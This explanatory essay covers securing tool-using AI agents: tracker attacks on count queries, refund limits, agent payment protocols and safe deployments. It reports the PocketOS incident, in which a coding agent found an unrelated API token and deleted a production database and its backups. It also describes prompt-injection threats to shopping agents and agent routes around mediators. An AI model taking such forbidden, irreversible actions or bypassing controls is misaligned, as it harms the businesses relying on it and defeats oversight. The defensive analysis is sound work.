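Forbidding filters on hidden fields also rules out statistics that the shop's manager might find useful, such as how past disputes vary by town and product. The shop could let the agent count orders by dispute history, without listing them, and refuse any count that covers fewer than two orders. Census offices face the same problem when they publish figures about groups while protecting the privacy of the people in them.

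In 1979, Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, showed that a minimum group size almost never protects individuals. The database must also refuse very large groups, since a count of seven out of eight orders reveals the eighth by subtraction. With n records and a minimum of k, it answers a query only if

**k ≤ count ≤ n − k**

The row-level rule leaves eight orders visible, so with a minimum of two, the shop's database answers when the count is from two to six.

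Suppose somebody knows that Okoro lives in Ashby and bought a coffee machine, and wants to know whether Okoro has ever disputed a payment. A direct count would cover one order at most, so the database refuses it. The agent can ask these questions instead:

| Orders to count | Answer |
|---|---|
| from Ashby | 4 |
| from Ashby, but not for a coffee machine | 3 |
| from Ashby, and either not for a coffee machine or from someone with a past dispute | 4 |

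The first two answers differ by one, so Ashby has exactly one coffee-machine order, which must be Okoro's. The third group contains everything in the second, plus Okoro's order if Okoro has a past dispute. The third group is one larger than the second, so Okoro has a past dispute. Every answer was within the permitted range.

Denning and colleagues call the second group an individual tracker because it helps the questioner track down facts about one person. The same subtraction works on totals. Their example is an invented college with 12 employees, whose database answers queries only about groups of at least two people. The women there earn a total of $90,000, and the women who aren't computer-science professors earn a total of $75,000. The college has one female computer-science professor, so she earns $15,000.

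An individual tracker requires some prior knowledge of the person. Denning and colleagues also found general trackers, which work for every question and require no such knowledge. Any group T can serve as one if its size is between 2k and n − 2k. If C is a group too small for the database to count directly, then

**COUNT(C) = COUNT(C or T) + COUNT(C or not T) − n**

This works because the two counts on the right together include every record once and the records in C a second time. In the shop's table, "from Ashby" is a general tracker, with exactly four orders. Let C be the coffee-machine orders from Ashby whose customers have a past dispute. The group "C or Ashby" has 4 orders and "C or not Ashby" has 5. The agent adds the counts for the two towns to get n, which is 8, and then calculates that C contains 4 + 5 − 8 = 1 order.

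Denning and colleagues concluded that almost all databases have a general tracker and that it is usually easy to find. Their analysis assumes that the questioner can combine conditions freely with "and", "or" and "not", and that the records don't change during the attack. SQL allows these combinations, and a few counts run so quickly that new orders would rarely change the results.

### Group sizes, coarser counts and budgets

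Millstone and colleagues suggest minimum group sizes, coarser counts and query budgets as defences, but they tested none of them. The shop's small table is enough to find weaknesses in all three.

Raising the minimum group from two to three doesn't stop the attack on Okoro, because the three answers were 4, 3 and 4. With a minimum of four, the database answers only when a group contains exactly four of the eight orders, so it refuses the second question but still answers the first and third. Both answers are 4, so every Ashby order meets the condition in the third question, including Okoro's. Denning and colleagues reached the same conclusion about databases in general, that strict limits on group size make them useless for statistics and still don't secure individual records.

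Coarser counts are more effective. If the database rounds every count to the nearest five, all three answers become 5 and the subtraction reveals nothing. But the agent can search for a group whose size is close to a rounding boundary. For example, Ashby has two mug orders, a count that rounds to 0. If the agent adds Ashby's coffee-machine orders from customers with a past dispute, the count rises to three, which rounds to 5 and reveals the dispute again. Finding such a group takes trial and error, but an agent can do that with little effort.

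Adding random noise to results leaves no fixed boundary for an agent to find, but if each query gets fresh noise, the agent can repeat the query and average out the noise. Noise does more harm to legitimate queries about small groups. An error of two hardly matters in a count of 4,000 orders but makes a count of 4 meaningless.

A query budget limits how many questions an agent may ask. It would help against the letter-by-letter search, which needs dozens of counts, but not against the attack on Okoro, which needed only three, fewer than Ocean's harmless question about shared projects. A more precise version compares each new query with all earlier ones and refuses it if the answers together would reveal an individual. Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, class this as audit-based control. The record of queries would have to cover every agent and every member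 of staff, because two people can ask one question each and compare the answers. The check is also hard to compute. Denning and Schlorer note that proving that a set of published tables can't reveal a particular figure exactly is NP-complete, meaning that no known method stays fast as the tables grow.

The shop can avoid most of this by choosing the statistics in advance. It could compute a table of past disputes by town and item, and give the agent a tool that takes no arguments and returns that table. The agent then can't construct a tracker, but the manager can't get any breakdown the table leaves out.

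The table still has to be coarse enough to avoid identifying customers. One rule in the survey by Denning and Schlorer permits a table only if it averages at least k records per cell. In data from 27 databases, they found an identification risk of about 1% when k was 17. Two towns, three items and a yes-or-no dispute column make 12 cells, so the shop would need about 204 orders to meet that threshold. An average can hide a cell with a single customer, so the shop should also merge small cells. It should publish the table monthly rather than after every sale, because subtracting yesterday's table from today's could reveal one new customer's dispute history.

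## Payments

A payment involves several companies, so a shop can't set the rules alone, as it can when an agent reads its own database. The seller, the bank and the payment processor can each lose money if an agent pays by mistake. Before money moves, they need to know who authorized the payment, what it is for, the maximum amount, who will receive it, and when the authorization expires.

The shop faces this problem from both sides. Its own agent sends money out with `issue_refund`, and customers may send agents to buy from it:

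| | Refund by the shop's agent | Purchase by a customer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorized it | a member of staff | the customer |
| For what | one broken mug on A-1042 | one coffee machine |
| Up to what amount | €12 | €400 |
| To whom | the card that paid for A-1042 | the shop |
| Until when | the end of the day | Friday at 18:00 |

A payment tool's design can limit where an agent sends money. If `issue_refund` takes only an order number and an amount, and always refunds the card used for the order, a planted instruction can't make the agent send the money to a stranger's account. A version that accepted an account number would need a check on every recipient.

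### One purchase or a budget

A customer can authorize one specific purchase, such as a particular coffee machine from a named shop for 400 euros, or delegate a budget, such as up to 200 euros a month for coffee beans. A budget is a standing approval, so software can only check that each payment stays within its limits.

Checking a budget also requires a record of past payments. If m is the most that one payment may cost, n is the number of payments and B is the total budget, the agent can spend at most

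**min(n × m, B)**

If a customer allows an agent to make twelve monthly payments of up to 200 euros each, the agent can spend up to 2,400 euros, or up to 1,000 euros if the customer also sets a total budget of 1,000. If the customer limits neither the number of payments nor the total, the agent can spend any amount through repeated small payments.

Some consumer products still require the user to approve every purchase. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes Link, a wallet that gives an agent a one-time card or payment token after the user approves the request. *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Face ID Approval for Agent Purchases* (Levytam, 2026) reports a similar arrangement for eligible ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States.

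Budgets will probably follow, since frequent requests for approval lead to fatigue. Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may pay without asking. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents buying computing services within limits the user sets.

### Five refunds of 190 euros

Suppose the shop's mediator refuses any refund above 200 euros. Five refunds of 190 euros would all pass, at a total cost of 950 euros. To prevent this, the mediator needs a running total, and it should send a refund only if

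**paid + pending + requested ≤ limit**

Here "paid" is the amount refunded in the last 24 hours, and "pending" is the amount sent but not yet confirmed. With a limit of 400 euros, the first two refunds go through. The third would bring the total to 570 euros, so the mediator holds it.

The pending amount matters when calls arrive together. Suppose the shop has already refunded 190 euros and two more calls for 190 arrive at the same moment. Either call alone would bring the total to 380, so a mediator that updates the total only after payment would send both. The mediator has to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible step. It also needs a rolling 24-hour window, because a total that resets at midnight would allow 380 euros at 23:50 and another 380 at 00:10.

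The shop must also decide which refunds to add together:

| Running total for | Example of what it stops | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| each order | three refunds of €190 on one €400 coffee machine | one refund on each of five orders |
| each customer | repeated claims on several orders | one person with five accounts |
| each agent | refunds on many orders and accounts | the same refunds split between two agents |
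| the whole shop | refunds split between agents | small losses that stay below the limit every day |

A shop can apply all four at once. In the chipped-mug case, a shop-wide limit of 400 euros would have stopped the agent after 33 refunds, or 396 euros. If the wrong refunds were spread evenly through the list, about 28 of the 33 would have been wrong, costing the shop about 340 euros instead of 2,184. The limit would also delay valid refunds on a day when a whole delivery really did break, so staff need a way to raise it temporarily.

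### A refund that times out

When the connection drops during a refund, a retry may pay the customer twice, but giving up may leave the customer with nothing.

An idempotency key, a token that makes repetition harmless, solves this. The mediator creates a key for the refund, stores it, and sends it with the call. The payment provider records the key together with the outcome. When the same key arrives again, the provider returns the recorded outcome without paying a second time. With a limit of 400 euros, a morning at the shop might look like this:

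| Time | Refund requested | Key | What the mediator does | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | €190 on A-1043 | K1 | sends it; the connection drops | €190 |
| 10:01 | the same refund again | K1 | resends it; the provider returns the first outcome | €190 |
| 10:05 | €190 on A-1047 | K2 | sends it | €380 |
| 10:06 | €190 on A-1049 | K3 | holds it, because the total would be €570 | €380 |

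The idempotency key has to identify the refund. The message ID won't work, because under the Model Context Protocol a retry gets a new one. The model shouldn't write the key either, since it may write a different one for each attempt. A key computed from the order number and the amount can block a legitimate refund. If a customer reports a second broken mug on the same order, the provider would treat the second 12-euro refund as a repeat and pay nothing. The shop can avoid this by numbering each claim and deriving the key from the claim number.

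An idempotency key prevents duplicate payments only while the provider keeps a record of it. It doesn't stop an agent from opening a second claim for the same item, though the running total for the order limits the loss. After a timeout, the mediator should keep the amount reserved until the provider confirms whether it paid.

### Google's signed mandates

When a customer's agent buys from the shop, the seller has no record of what the customer told the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides one through mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. Only the holder of a private key can produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if the record has changed since it was signed.

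AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Because the mandates are separate, the seller doesn't see the card details and the bank doesn't see the list of goods.

Suppose a customer is present and wants a 400-euro coffee machine. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs its contents and price. The agent drafts the checkout and payment mandates and passes them to the trusted surface, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The customer reads them there and approves with a fingerprint. The agent exchanges the signed payment mandate for a payment token, then gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate.

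| Party | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Trusted surface | that the customer is present and consents to both mandates |
| Credential provider, such as a digital wallet | the signature and terms of the payment mandate, before it releases the token |
| Shop | the signature on the checkout mandate, and that it matches the current cart |
| Payment processor | that the payment was authorized for this cart |

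Both mandates contain a hash of the signed cart. If the shop raised the price after the customer approved the cart, the hashes would no longer match. Afterwards, the shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If the customer won't be present, the customer signs open mandates, which set conditions for a later purchase. For "buy this coffee machine if it falls to 350 euros by Friday", the open payment mandate might contain:

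```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 35000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "shop_1", "name": "The invented shop" }] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "Qm4t..." }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": { "kty": "EC", "crv": "P-256", "x": "b7Rk...", "y": "Zp2w..." } },
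  "exp": 1795802400
}
```

The constraints limit the amount and the recipient, and tie the payment to the matching checkout mandate, which specifies the machine. The `cnf` field holds the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandate couldn't use it without the agent's private key. The last field is the deadline, as a count of seconds. When the price falls, the agent signs closed mandates for the actual cart and presents them with the open ones. The other parties check the agent's and customer's signatures and every constraint. They must reject any constraint they don't recognize. The shop can send an unclear case back to the customer for direct approval.

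An amount range applies to each payment. For repeated purchases, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* adds a recurrence rule, such as monthly with at most 12 payments, and a budget for the total. Whoever checks the budget has to keep a running total of earlier payments, as the shop does for refunds.

AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as a whole number of cents, so the 35000 above means 350 euros, but the example under that definition uses 100.50. The definition of a budget doesn't specify cents, and its example is 1000.00. A developer who writes a budget of 35000 to mean 350 euros might therefore authorize 35,000 euros.

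### What a mandate leaves unproved

A valid mandate proves only that somebody's key signed a particular record, not that the customer read it carefully or that the purchase fits what the customer wanted. Suppose the customer asked for a 110-volt machine and the agent chose the 230-volt model. If the trusted surface shows only the name and price, the customer may approve the purchase, and every later check will pass.

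AP2 lets the company that provides the agent show the mandate to the customer and then sign it with the company's own key. The shop then has to trust that company's claim that the customer consented. Alternatively, the customer's device can sign with a credential from an outside issuer, such as a bank. The shop then doesn't need to trust each agent company separately, but it still has to trust the issuer and the screen that the customer used.

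### If an attacker controls the shopping agent

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model in a purchase as a potential attacker. Its documentation lists ways to misuse the protocol and a rule against each:

| Misuse | AP2's rule | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| using a stolen payment mandate for a different cart | the mandate must refer to its own cart or open checkout mandate | nothing, if every party checks the reference |
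| reusing an open mandate with somebody else's signature | the open mandate must contain the agent's key | misuse by software that can use that key |
| changing the payment on its way | the provider and processor must verify the signature | consent obtained by misleading the customer |
| steering the agent to a bad product | the constraints must hold | the worst product that the constraints allow |
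| spending the same open mandate twice | the agent's ordinary code must not sign overlapping purchases | a second purchase, if that code fails |

These are rules for people who build AP2 systems, and they don't measure how well any system resists attack. The rule against spending twice looks weaker than the rest. AP2 makes the shopping agent's software responsible for enforcing it, while credential providers, card networks and processors may refuse an overlapping purchase but don't have to. If an attacker could make the agent sign two carts of 350 euros against one mandate, each cart would be within the amount limit.

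AP2 suggests that the model call a tool for signing, and that ordinary code check each closed mandate before using the key. The signing key, like a database login, needs complete mediation. A credential provider that refuses second payments would be a useful backup because it doesn't depend on the agent's developer.

Spending limits help only if they are tight. An open mandate for "a coffee machine under 400 euros, from any of ten sellers" lets a manipulated agent pay 399 euros for a machine worth 100. The customer would limit the loss more by naming the machine.

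The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, now officially hosts AP2. But as of 28 July 2026, Lumar, a vendor of website scans, had found no verified production deployment of it by an outside company.

### Restricted tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) limits the payment token instead of requiring a signed mandate. The protocol has separate parts for checkout and payment. Stripe lists 2026-04-17 as the latest version of the specification.

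Suppose a customer asks an assistant on an AI platform for the 400-euro coffee machine. The assistant opens a checkout session with the shop, which returns the current cart and total. Agentic Commerce Protocol requires the seller to return this authoritative cart with every response, so the assistant needn't guess the price. The platform then sends the customer's card details to the shop's payment provider with an allowance like this:

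```json
{
  "reason": "one_time",
  "max_amount": 40000,
  "currency": "eur",
  "merchant_id": "shop_1",
  "checkout_session_id": "cs_318",
  "expires_at": "2026-11-27T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The payment provider stores the card and returns a token to the platform, which passes it to the shop. The shop charges the token through the same provider and creates the order. Adyen, one such provider, ties the token to the amount, the seller, the checkout session and an expiry time, so a thief couldn't use it at another shop or for a larger sum.

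In this purchase, the platform is responsible for getting the customer's approval, the shop for the cart, and the payment provider for the limits on the token. The provider also has to confirm that the request came from the platform. Checkout.com, another payment company, requires the request to include a timestamp and a signature made with a secret it shares with the platform, according to its *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The signature proves that the sender held the secret, but it isn't evidence of the customer's approval, because the customer hasn't signed anything. It is also weaker evidence for outsiders than a mandate, because either holder of the secret could have produced it.

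The allowance specifies a checkout session but not the cart's contents. If the cart changed to a different 400-euro item within the same session, the token's limits would still allow the charge, but AP2's hash would no longer match. ACP therefore relies more on the shop and the platform to keep the cart as the customer approved it.

Implementations also differ in what they support. Worldpay limits these tokens to guest card payments and doesn't offer 3DS, which lets a bank ask its customer to confirm a card payment. According to Eco, a vendor, the token request carries an idempotency key. The shop's subsequent charge needs its own protection against duplication.

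In March 2026, OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT and was the best-known use of ACP. Fortune (2026) attributes the failure to errors and to the fee OpenAI charged sellers. OpenAI, quoted in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI cambia l'esperienza di acquisto in ChatGPT*, blamed a lack of flexibility and said it would let sellers use their own checkouts. Sellers can still use ACP to show their products in ChatGPT. Lumar's *ACP*, checked on 17 November 2026, describes adoption as at the early pilot stage and receding.

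### Visa's signed requests and card tokens

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is instead meant to help shops distinguish approved shopping agents from hostile bots. Visa announced it in October 2025 and limited the first specifications to its own network.

When a customer's agent visits a shop, it adds a signature to its web request. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that the shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that the shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, compares the signature with Visa's registry of approved agents. According to Help Net Security's *Visa’s Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*, the signed information also indicates whether the agent intends to look at a product or buy it. Each signature works only once, so an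 eavesdropper can't replay an old request.

A valid signature establishes which agent sent the request and that nobody altered it. However, an approved agent following a planted instruction would still produce a valid signature, and the agent, not the customer, declares the intention to buy. If an agent orders a coffee machine, the shop can't infer from the signature or the declared intention that a customer wanted it.

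Under a scheme that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026, Visa issues card tokens that are each bound to one agent and authorizes payments in real time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. The customer sets spending caps, restrictions on sellers, and the amount above which the agent must ask for approval. In a purchase that used both this scheme and agent signatures, the shop would check the agent's signature, the customer would have to approve a payment above that amount, and Visa's network would process the token.

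These controls suit a delegated budget better than an ACP token does, since the token covers a single purchase. During the trial, however, customers must approve each transaction, and Global News reports that agents can pay only sellers that OpenAI has approved.

Mastercard has worked with Google on a related design called Verifiable Intent. The anonymous site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu describes it as a tamper-proof log of the agent actions a user authorized.

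The schemes serve partly different purposes, so a seller could use more than one. Visa's protocol identifies the agent, and an ACP token limits one charge. Only AP2 gives the seller a signed record of what the customer approved, though in some setups the agent's provider signs it rather than the customer.

### Who pays for a mistake

When a customer disputes a card payment, their bank may take the money back from the seller, which is called a chargeback. The payment schemes supply evidence for such disputes but leave most liability decisions to existing rules.

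Under AP2, an investigator can recompute the hash of the cart and check it against the mandates and receipts. A match shows what the shop offered and what somebody signed. AP2 describes this as evidence that helps card networks decide who is responsible. The specification does not cover the details of dispute resolution, including how long each party must keep the records, so the shop should store the signed cart, the checkout mandate and both receipts for as long as a customer can still dispute the payment.

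ACP assigns the work more directly. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the seller and its payment provider remain responsible for refunds, chargebacks and legal compliance, and OpenAI is not the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale. The seller therefore receives a wrong purchase by someone's assistant as an ordinary chargeback. This arrangement doesn't determine whether the seller can recover the loss from anyone.

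Banks have warned that customers may report an agent's purchases as fraud. According to Global News, Visa executive Forestell told reporters that Visa will apply its usual test of whether the customer intended the purchase and the seller processed it correctly. He acknowledged that the outcome might change if both conditions were met but something else went wrong.

The 230-volt coffee machine is an example. The agent chose the wrong model, but AP2's records would let the customer prove that they meant to buy a machine and the shop prove that it delivered the one in the cart. The records wouldn't show whether the agent's developer should pay, especially if the customer's request for 110 volts is recorded only in the developer's conversation logs.

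Wrong refunds by the shop's own agent are simpler and probably worse for the shop. The agent used the shop's credential and the provider carried out a valid instruction, so the shop has little basis for a claim against the provider. It can ask the customers to return the money, but for 182 refunds of 12 euros each, the staff time might cost more than the shop recovers.

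## Deployments and destructive changes

A wrong refund costs the shop at most the amount in the call. The damage from a bad deployment has no such limit, because `deploy_release` installs code that can change prices, delete records and send messages, none of which appears in the call's two arguments. The shop therefore has to set up deployments so that people can review a change before it reaches customers and reverse most of it afterwards.

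### Version 2.4 on its way to customers

Suppose version 2.4 of the shop's website does four things. It introduces a new checkout page and a new price list, in which someone mistyped the price of the 400-euro coffee machine as 4 euros. It deletes the delivery notes column from the order database, because staff are tired of finding refund demands there. When it first starts, it emails 3,000 customers about the new range.

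The agent begins in a separate environment, the test server, which has its own database and credentials and can't send real email. If the checkout page crashes there, no customer notices. The shop could also create a temporary environment for each change. Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, describes this arrangement in *Preview Deployments with PR Environments*. Each environment contains the changes from one branch of the code, so a tester who finds a fault knows where it came from. But the separation fails if a password stored on the test server also opens the live database.

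Next comes a preview, which lists what the deployment would change on the live site without changing it:

```
code      checkout page     14 files
price     coffee machine    400.00 -> 4.00
database  orders.note       delete column (8,214 values)
email     new-range         3,000 recipients
```

A reviewer would probably spot the price within seconds. However, a deployment tool can list only the effects it can work out in advance. It can compare two price lists or two database layouts, but it would miss the email unless the developers had declared it, because the instruction to send it is another line of code.

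With staged changes, edits collect in a batch and take effect only when someone deploys them. In Railway's *Staged Changes*, the reviewer sees the old and new values side by side and can discard one change while keeping the others. A shop could discard a change to its price list and still deploy its new checkout page. The agent can prepare all the changes, as long as it can't also deploy them.

A gradual release sends a small share of visitors to the new version first. If nobody noticed the price, the cost would be roughly

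**orders per hour × share of visitors × hours until someone notices × loss per order**

Suppose 100 visitors an hour would buy a coffee machine at 4 euros, and the shop loses 396 euros on each. Releasing to everyone costs the shop 39,600 euros in the first hour, while releasing to 5% of visitors costs 1,980. A small release can easily miss rare faults, though. If the new checkout page fails on one order in a thousand, the chance of seeing a failure in the first 50 orders is only about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). A small release also limits only the damage that depends on how many visitors get the new version. Even at 5%, the notes column disappears for everybody, and the first copy of version 2.4 to start sends all 3,000 emails.

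Rolling back restores version 2.3, usually within minutes. But version 2.3 uses the notes column that version 2.4 deleted from the database, so it may not run. Developers usually avoid this by splitting the change across two releases. Version 2.4 stops using the column, and a later version deletes it once nobody expects to return to version 2.3.

Delayed deletion hides the data at once and destroys it only after a waiting period. For anything that gets past the delay, the shop needs an independent backup, a copy that can't be destroyed by whatever destroyed the original. If the shop restores its 02:00 backup at 14:00, it loses twelve hours of orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces that loss by keeping a log of changes, which the shop can use to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen moment. Railway puts the rebuilt copy in a second database, so a mistaken restore doesn't overwrite the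 original.

| Effect of version 2.4 | Way back | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| broken checkout page | rollback | sales lost in the meantime |
| coffee machine at €4 | rollback | the orders placed at that price |
| missing delivery notes | delayed deletion or a backup | the loss of notes newer than the backup |
| email to 3,000 customers | none | the email, plus any correction |

The email is the only entry that can't be undone, so it shouldn't be part of the deployment. If the shop gives the email its own tool, the mediator can hold that call and let the deployment go ahead.

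### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records.

The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging (test) environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It lacked a credential for that, so it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had made the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a single web request containing the command `volumeDelete`.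 Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

The deleted volume held production data, and the deletion also removed its backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The database restored from the old copy lacked customers who had signed up in the last three months, but the payment company Stripe continued to bill them. A shop that restored its order database would likewise have no record of any refunds issued since the backup.

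In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and agrees about the command and the token. The token had account scope, the widest that Railway offers. A person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

This gap was public knowledge. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command deleted a volume permanently. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained the difference to a customer whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. Three weeks before the PocketOS deletion, Railway (2026) had added the 48-hour delay to its command for deleting a whole project. The company evidently thought the delay worthwhile but had not yet added it to every deletion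 route.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Railway then changed the API to delay volume deletions by 48 hours, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and said it would reconsider the screen where customers create tokens.

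### Where the accounts conflict

| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | every token has full authority | narrower tokens existed, but the screen didn't make the choice obvious |
| Backups | they sat in the same volume and vanished with it | they only looked unavailable, and off-site copies exist for disasters |
| Response | no answer after more than 30 hours | data back 30 minutes after making contact |

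Crane's complaint about tokens is sound but overstated. Railway's *Public API* lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment within a project, so a token for the staging environment couldn't have authorized a request to production. But Crane wanted a token that could only manage domains, and none of the listed types is limited to one kind of operation.

It is less clear what happened to the backups. Railway's *Backups* still lists as a known limitation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, which supports Crane's reading, at least for backups that customers schedule themselves. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups for every customer, but doesn't specify which copy was used to recover PocketOS's data.

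The response times are compatible, since each side measures from a different moment. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, stepped in the moment he found out. That doesn't quite fit Crane's first post, which says Crane publicly alerted Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion and quotes Cooper's astonished reply, but later complains that Cooper hadn't responded in public.

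Other customers shouldn't count on the same rescue. In *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request* (shkumbin), a customer pleaded with Railway to restore a database that had been deleted along with its project about two and a half months earlier. Railway's support replied that its platform-level copies are for its own disasters and that it can't restore what users delete once the two-day window has passed. There may have been no copy left by then, but the stated policy would have excluded PocketOS too. A business that depends on its data should keep a copy with another company, under a credential that no agent can access.

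### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared the volume, and had broken its rule against destructive commands. Much of the press coverage treated this as a confession.

The agent's answer is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model writes such an answer by continuing the conversation, as it does with any text, and by then the conversation included the deletion and an angry question about it. An apology listing every broken rule is a likely continuation whatever led to the command. The answer may still be right. The part about the rules can be checked against Cursor's published instructions and Crane's own, which he says it matches, but its claim that it guessed about staging can't be checked that way.

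ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes Darren Guccione, the head of a security company, who finds the explanation revealing and concludes that the real failure was access control. His conclusion seems right, but the token's scope and the API's lack of a delay, both confirmed by Railway, are enough to support it without the explanation.

### Routes round the mediator

PocketOS's agent sent its request to Railway from a shell, where it could run any command, using a credential that nobody had given it. The request would therefore have bypassed even a flawless mediator in front of every tool PocketOS meant the agent to use for Railway. The shop's agent could likewise replace the website without calling `deploy_release` if it had a shell and found the hosting company's token.

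Complete mediation is therefore a property of everything the agent can reach, and a developer can't establish it by inspecting the wrapper. The shop can close the extra routes in three places:

| Where | Remedy | In the PocketOS case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | an isolated machine with no stray credentials and few permitted web addresses | no token to find and no path to the API | agents that someone runs elsewhere |
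| Credential | a token for staging only | Railway refuses to delete a production volume | any wider token within reach |
| Service | a 48-hour delay on every deletion | the software goes down, but the data survives | losses that don't count as deletions |

A harness that scans shell commands for dangerous words such as `volumeDelete` would catch the request as the PocketOS agent wrote it, but would miss the same request inside a script. Removing the network path and the stray files is more reliable. In September, Railway made isolated machines for coding agents available to all its customers (*Changelog #0308*, 2026). Customers can also connect such a machine to the private network that holds the live databases, which reduces the isolation.

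Narrow credentials take little effort to set up, but they protect only if the agent can't also reach a wider one, such as a developer's own login session on the same machine. In a thread started by mariocodesforfun, customers have asked Railway for read-only tokens to use with agents. According to a reply, tokens should inherit the role of the user who creates them. As a workaround, the shop could register the agent as a separate user with few rights and create its token from that account.

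Only the service receives requests from every route. Railway's API can't distinguish requests from agents, scripts and people, and delaying every deletion makes this unnecessary. Railway now applies the same project access rules to the dashboard, the API, the command line and the MCP server. But the service has no record of the task behind a request, so it can't check whether the customer wants a volume deleted. Refusing valid deletion requests would be wrong in most cases, so a delay is the better default.

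Crane would go further and require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. Typing the name wouldn't help much, since an agent with shell access can do that too. Railway's command for deleting a volume asks for confirmation, but according to Railway, adding `--yes` skips it. (A related command, for deleting single files in a volume, refuses to run for an AI agent.) Approval by email is stronger if the agent can't read the inbox, but it would stop the automatic scripts that many customers run at night. Railway instead emails customers a link to restore a volume after they delete it, according to its support bot in *Postgres DB Recovery* (2026). This lets scripts keep working and alerts the owner through a channel separate from the agent's.

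A small company should start with the delay and an outside backup, because they work even when somebody forgets about a token, and then narrow its credentials. Isolation takes the most effort to maintain, but it is the only one of these measures that also keeps the agent from reading the data a token gives access to.

### What a 48-hour delay doesn't cover

A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes the shop's volume at 18:00 on Friday and staff return at 09:00 on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data is gone. Someone would notice sooner if the volume supported a busy website, but might not if it held an archive of old invoices.

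The delay also applies only to deleting the volume, not to deleting data inside it. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes losing a production database to an SQL command that deletes a set of tables. The volume remained in place, so Railway had no volume deletion to reverse. An agent with a full database login could delete the shop's tables in the same way, and only a backup or point-in-time recovery would restore the orders.

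Backups can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected* (mycal2), Railway staff found that a customer's data had vanished before the oldest backup was made, so every backup held an empty database. They recovered the rows by another method. A shop that only checks whether its backups finish would miss this problem. It also needs to restore one now and then and count the orders in it.

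Delaying deletion also causes problems. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer couldn't install a replacement service because the old volume still took up the permitted space. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, was told that a volume was deleted, found it still listed, and tried the command five times. An agent could easily make the same mistake and start looking for a more forceful command. The tool's result should state that the volume is awaiting deletion and when it will be deleted.

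### Can predefined tools prevent this?

Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server instead of the raw API. Abdelwahab argues that agents can't "go rogue" through the server because it offers only tools Railway defined in advance.

This is true in a narrow sense. The server offers no tool for deleting a volume directly, so an agent with access only to that server couldn't have written the PocketOS request. Connecting the agent through a browser login also improves on a forgotten token in a file, because the user chooses which projects the agent can reach and no long-lived token stays on disk.

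But the claim isn't true in general, partly because one of the tools, `railway-agent`, passes requests in ordinary language to Railway's own AI agent. An earlier guide from Railway describes that agent as having a much broader set of tools than the server offers directly. Railway's *Changelog #0287* (2026) adds that it can act across an entire project. Access to this agent means that the server's list of predefined tools doesn't limit much.

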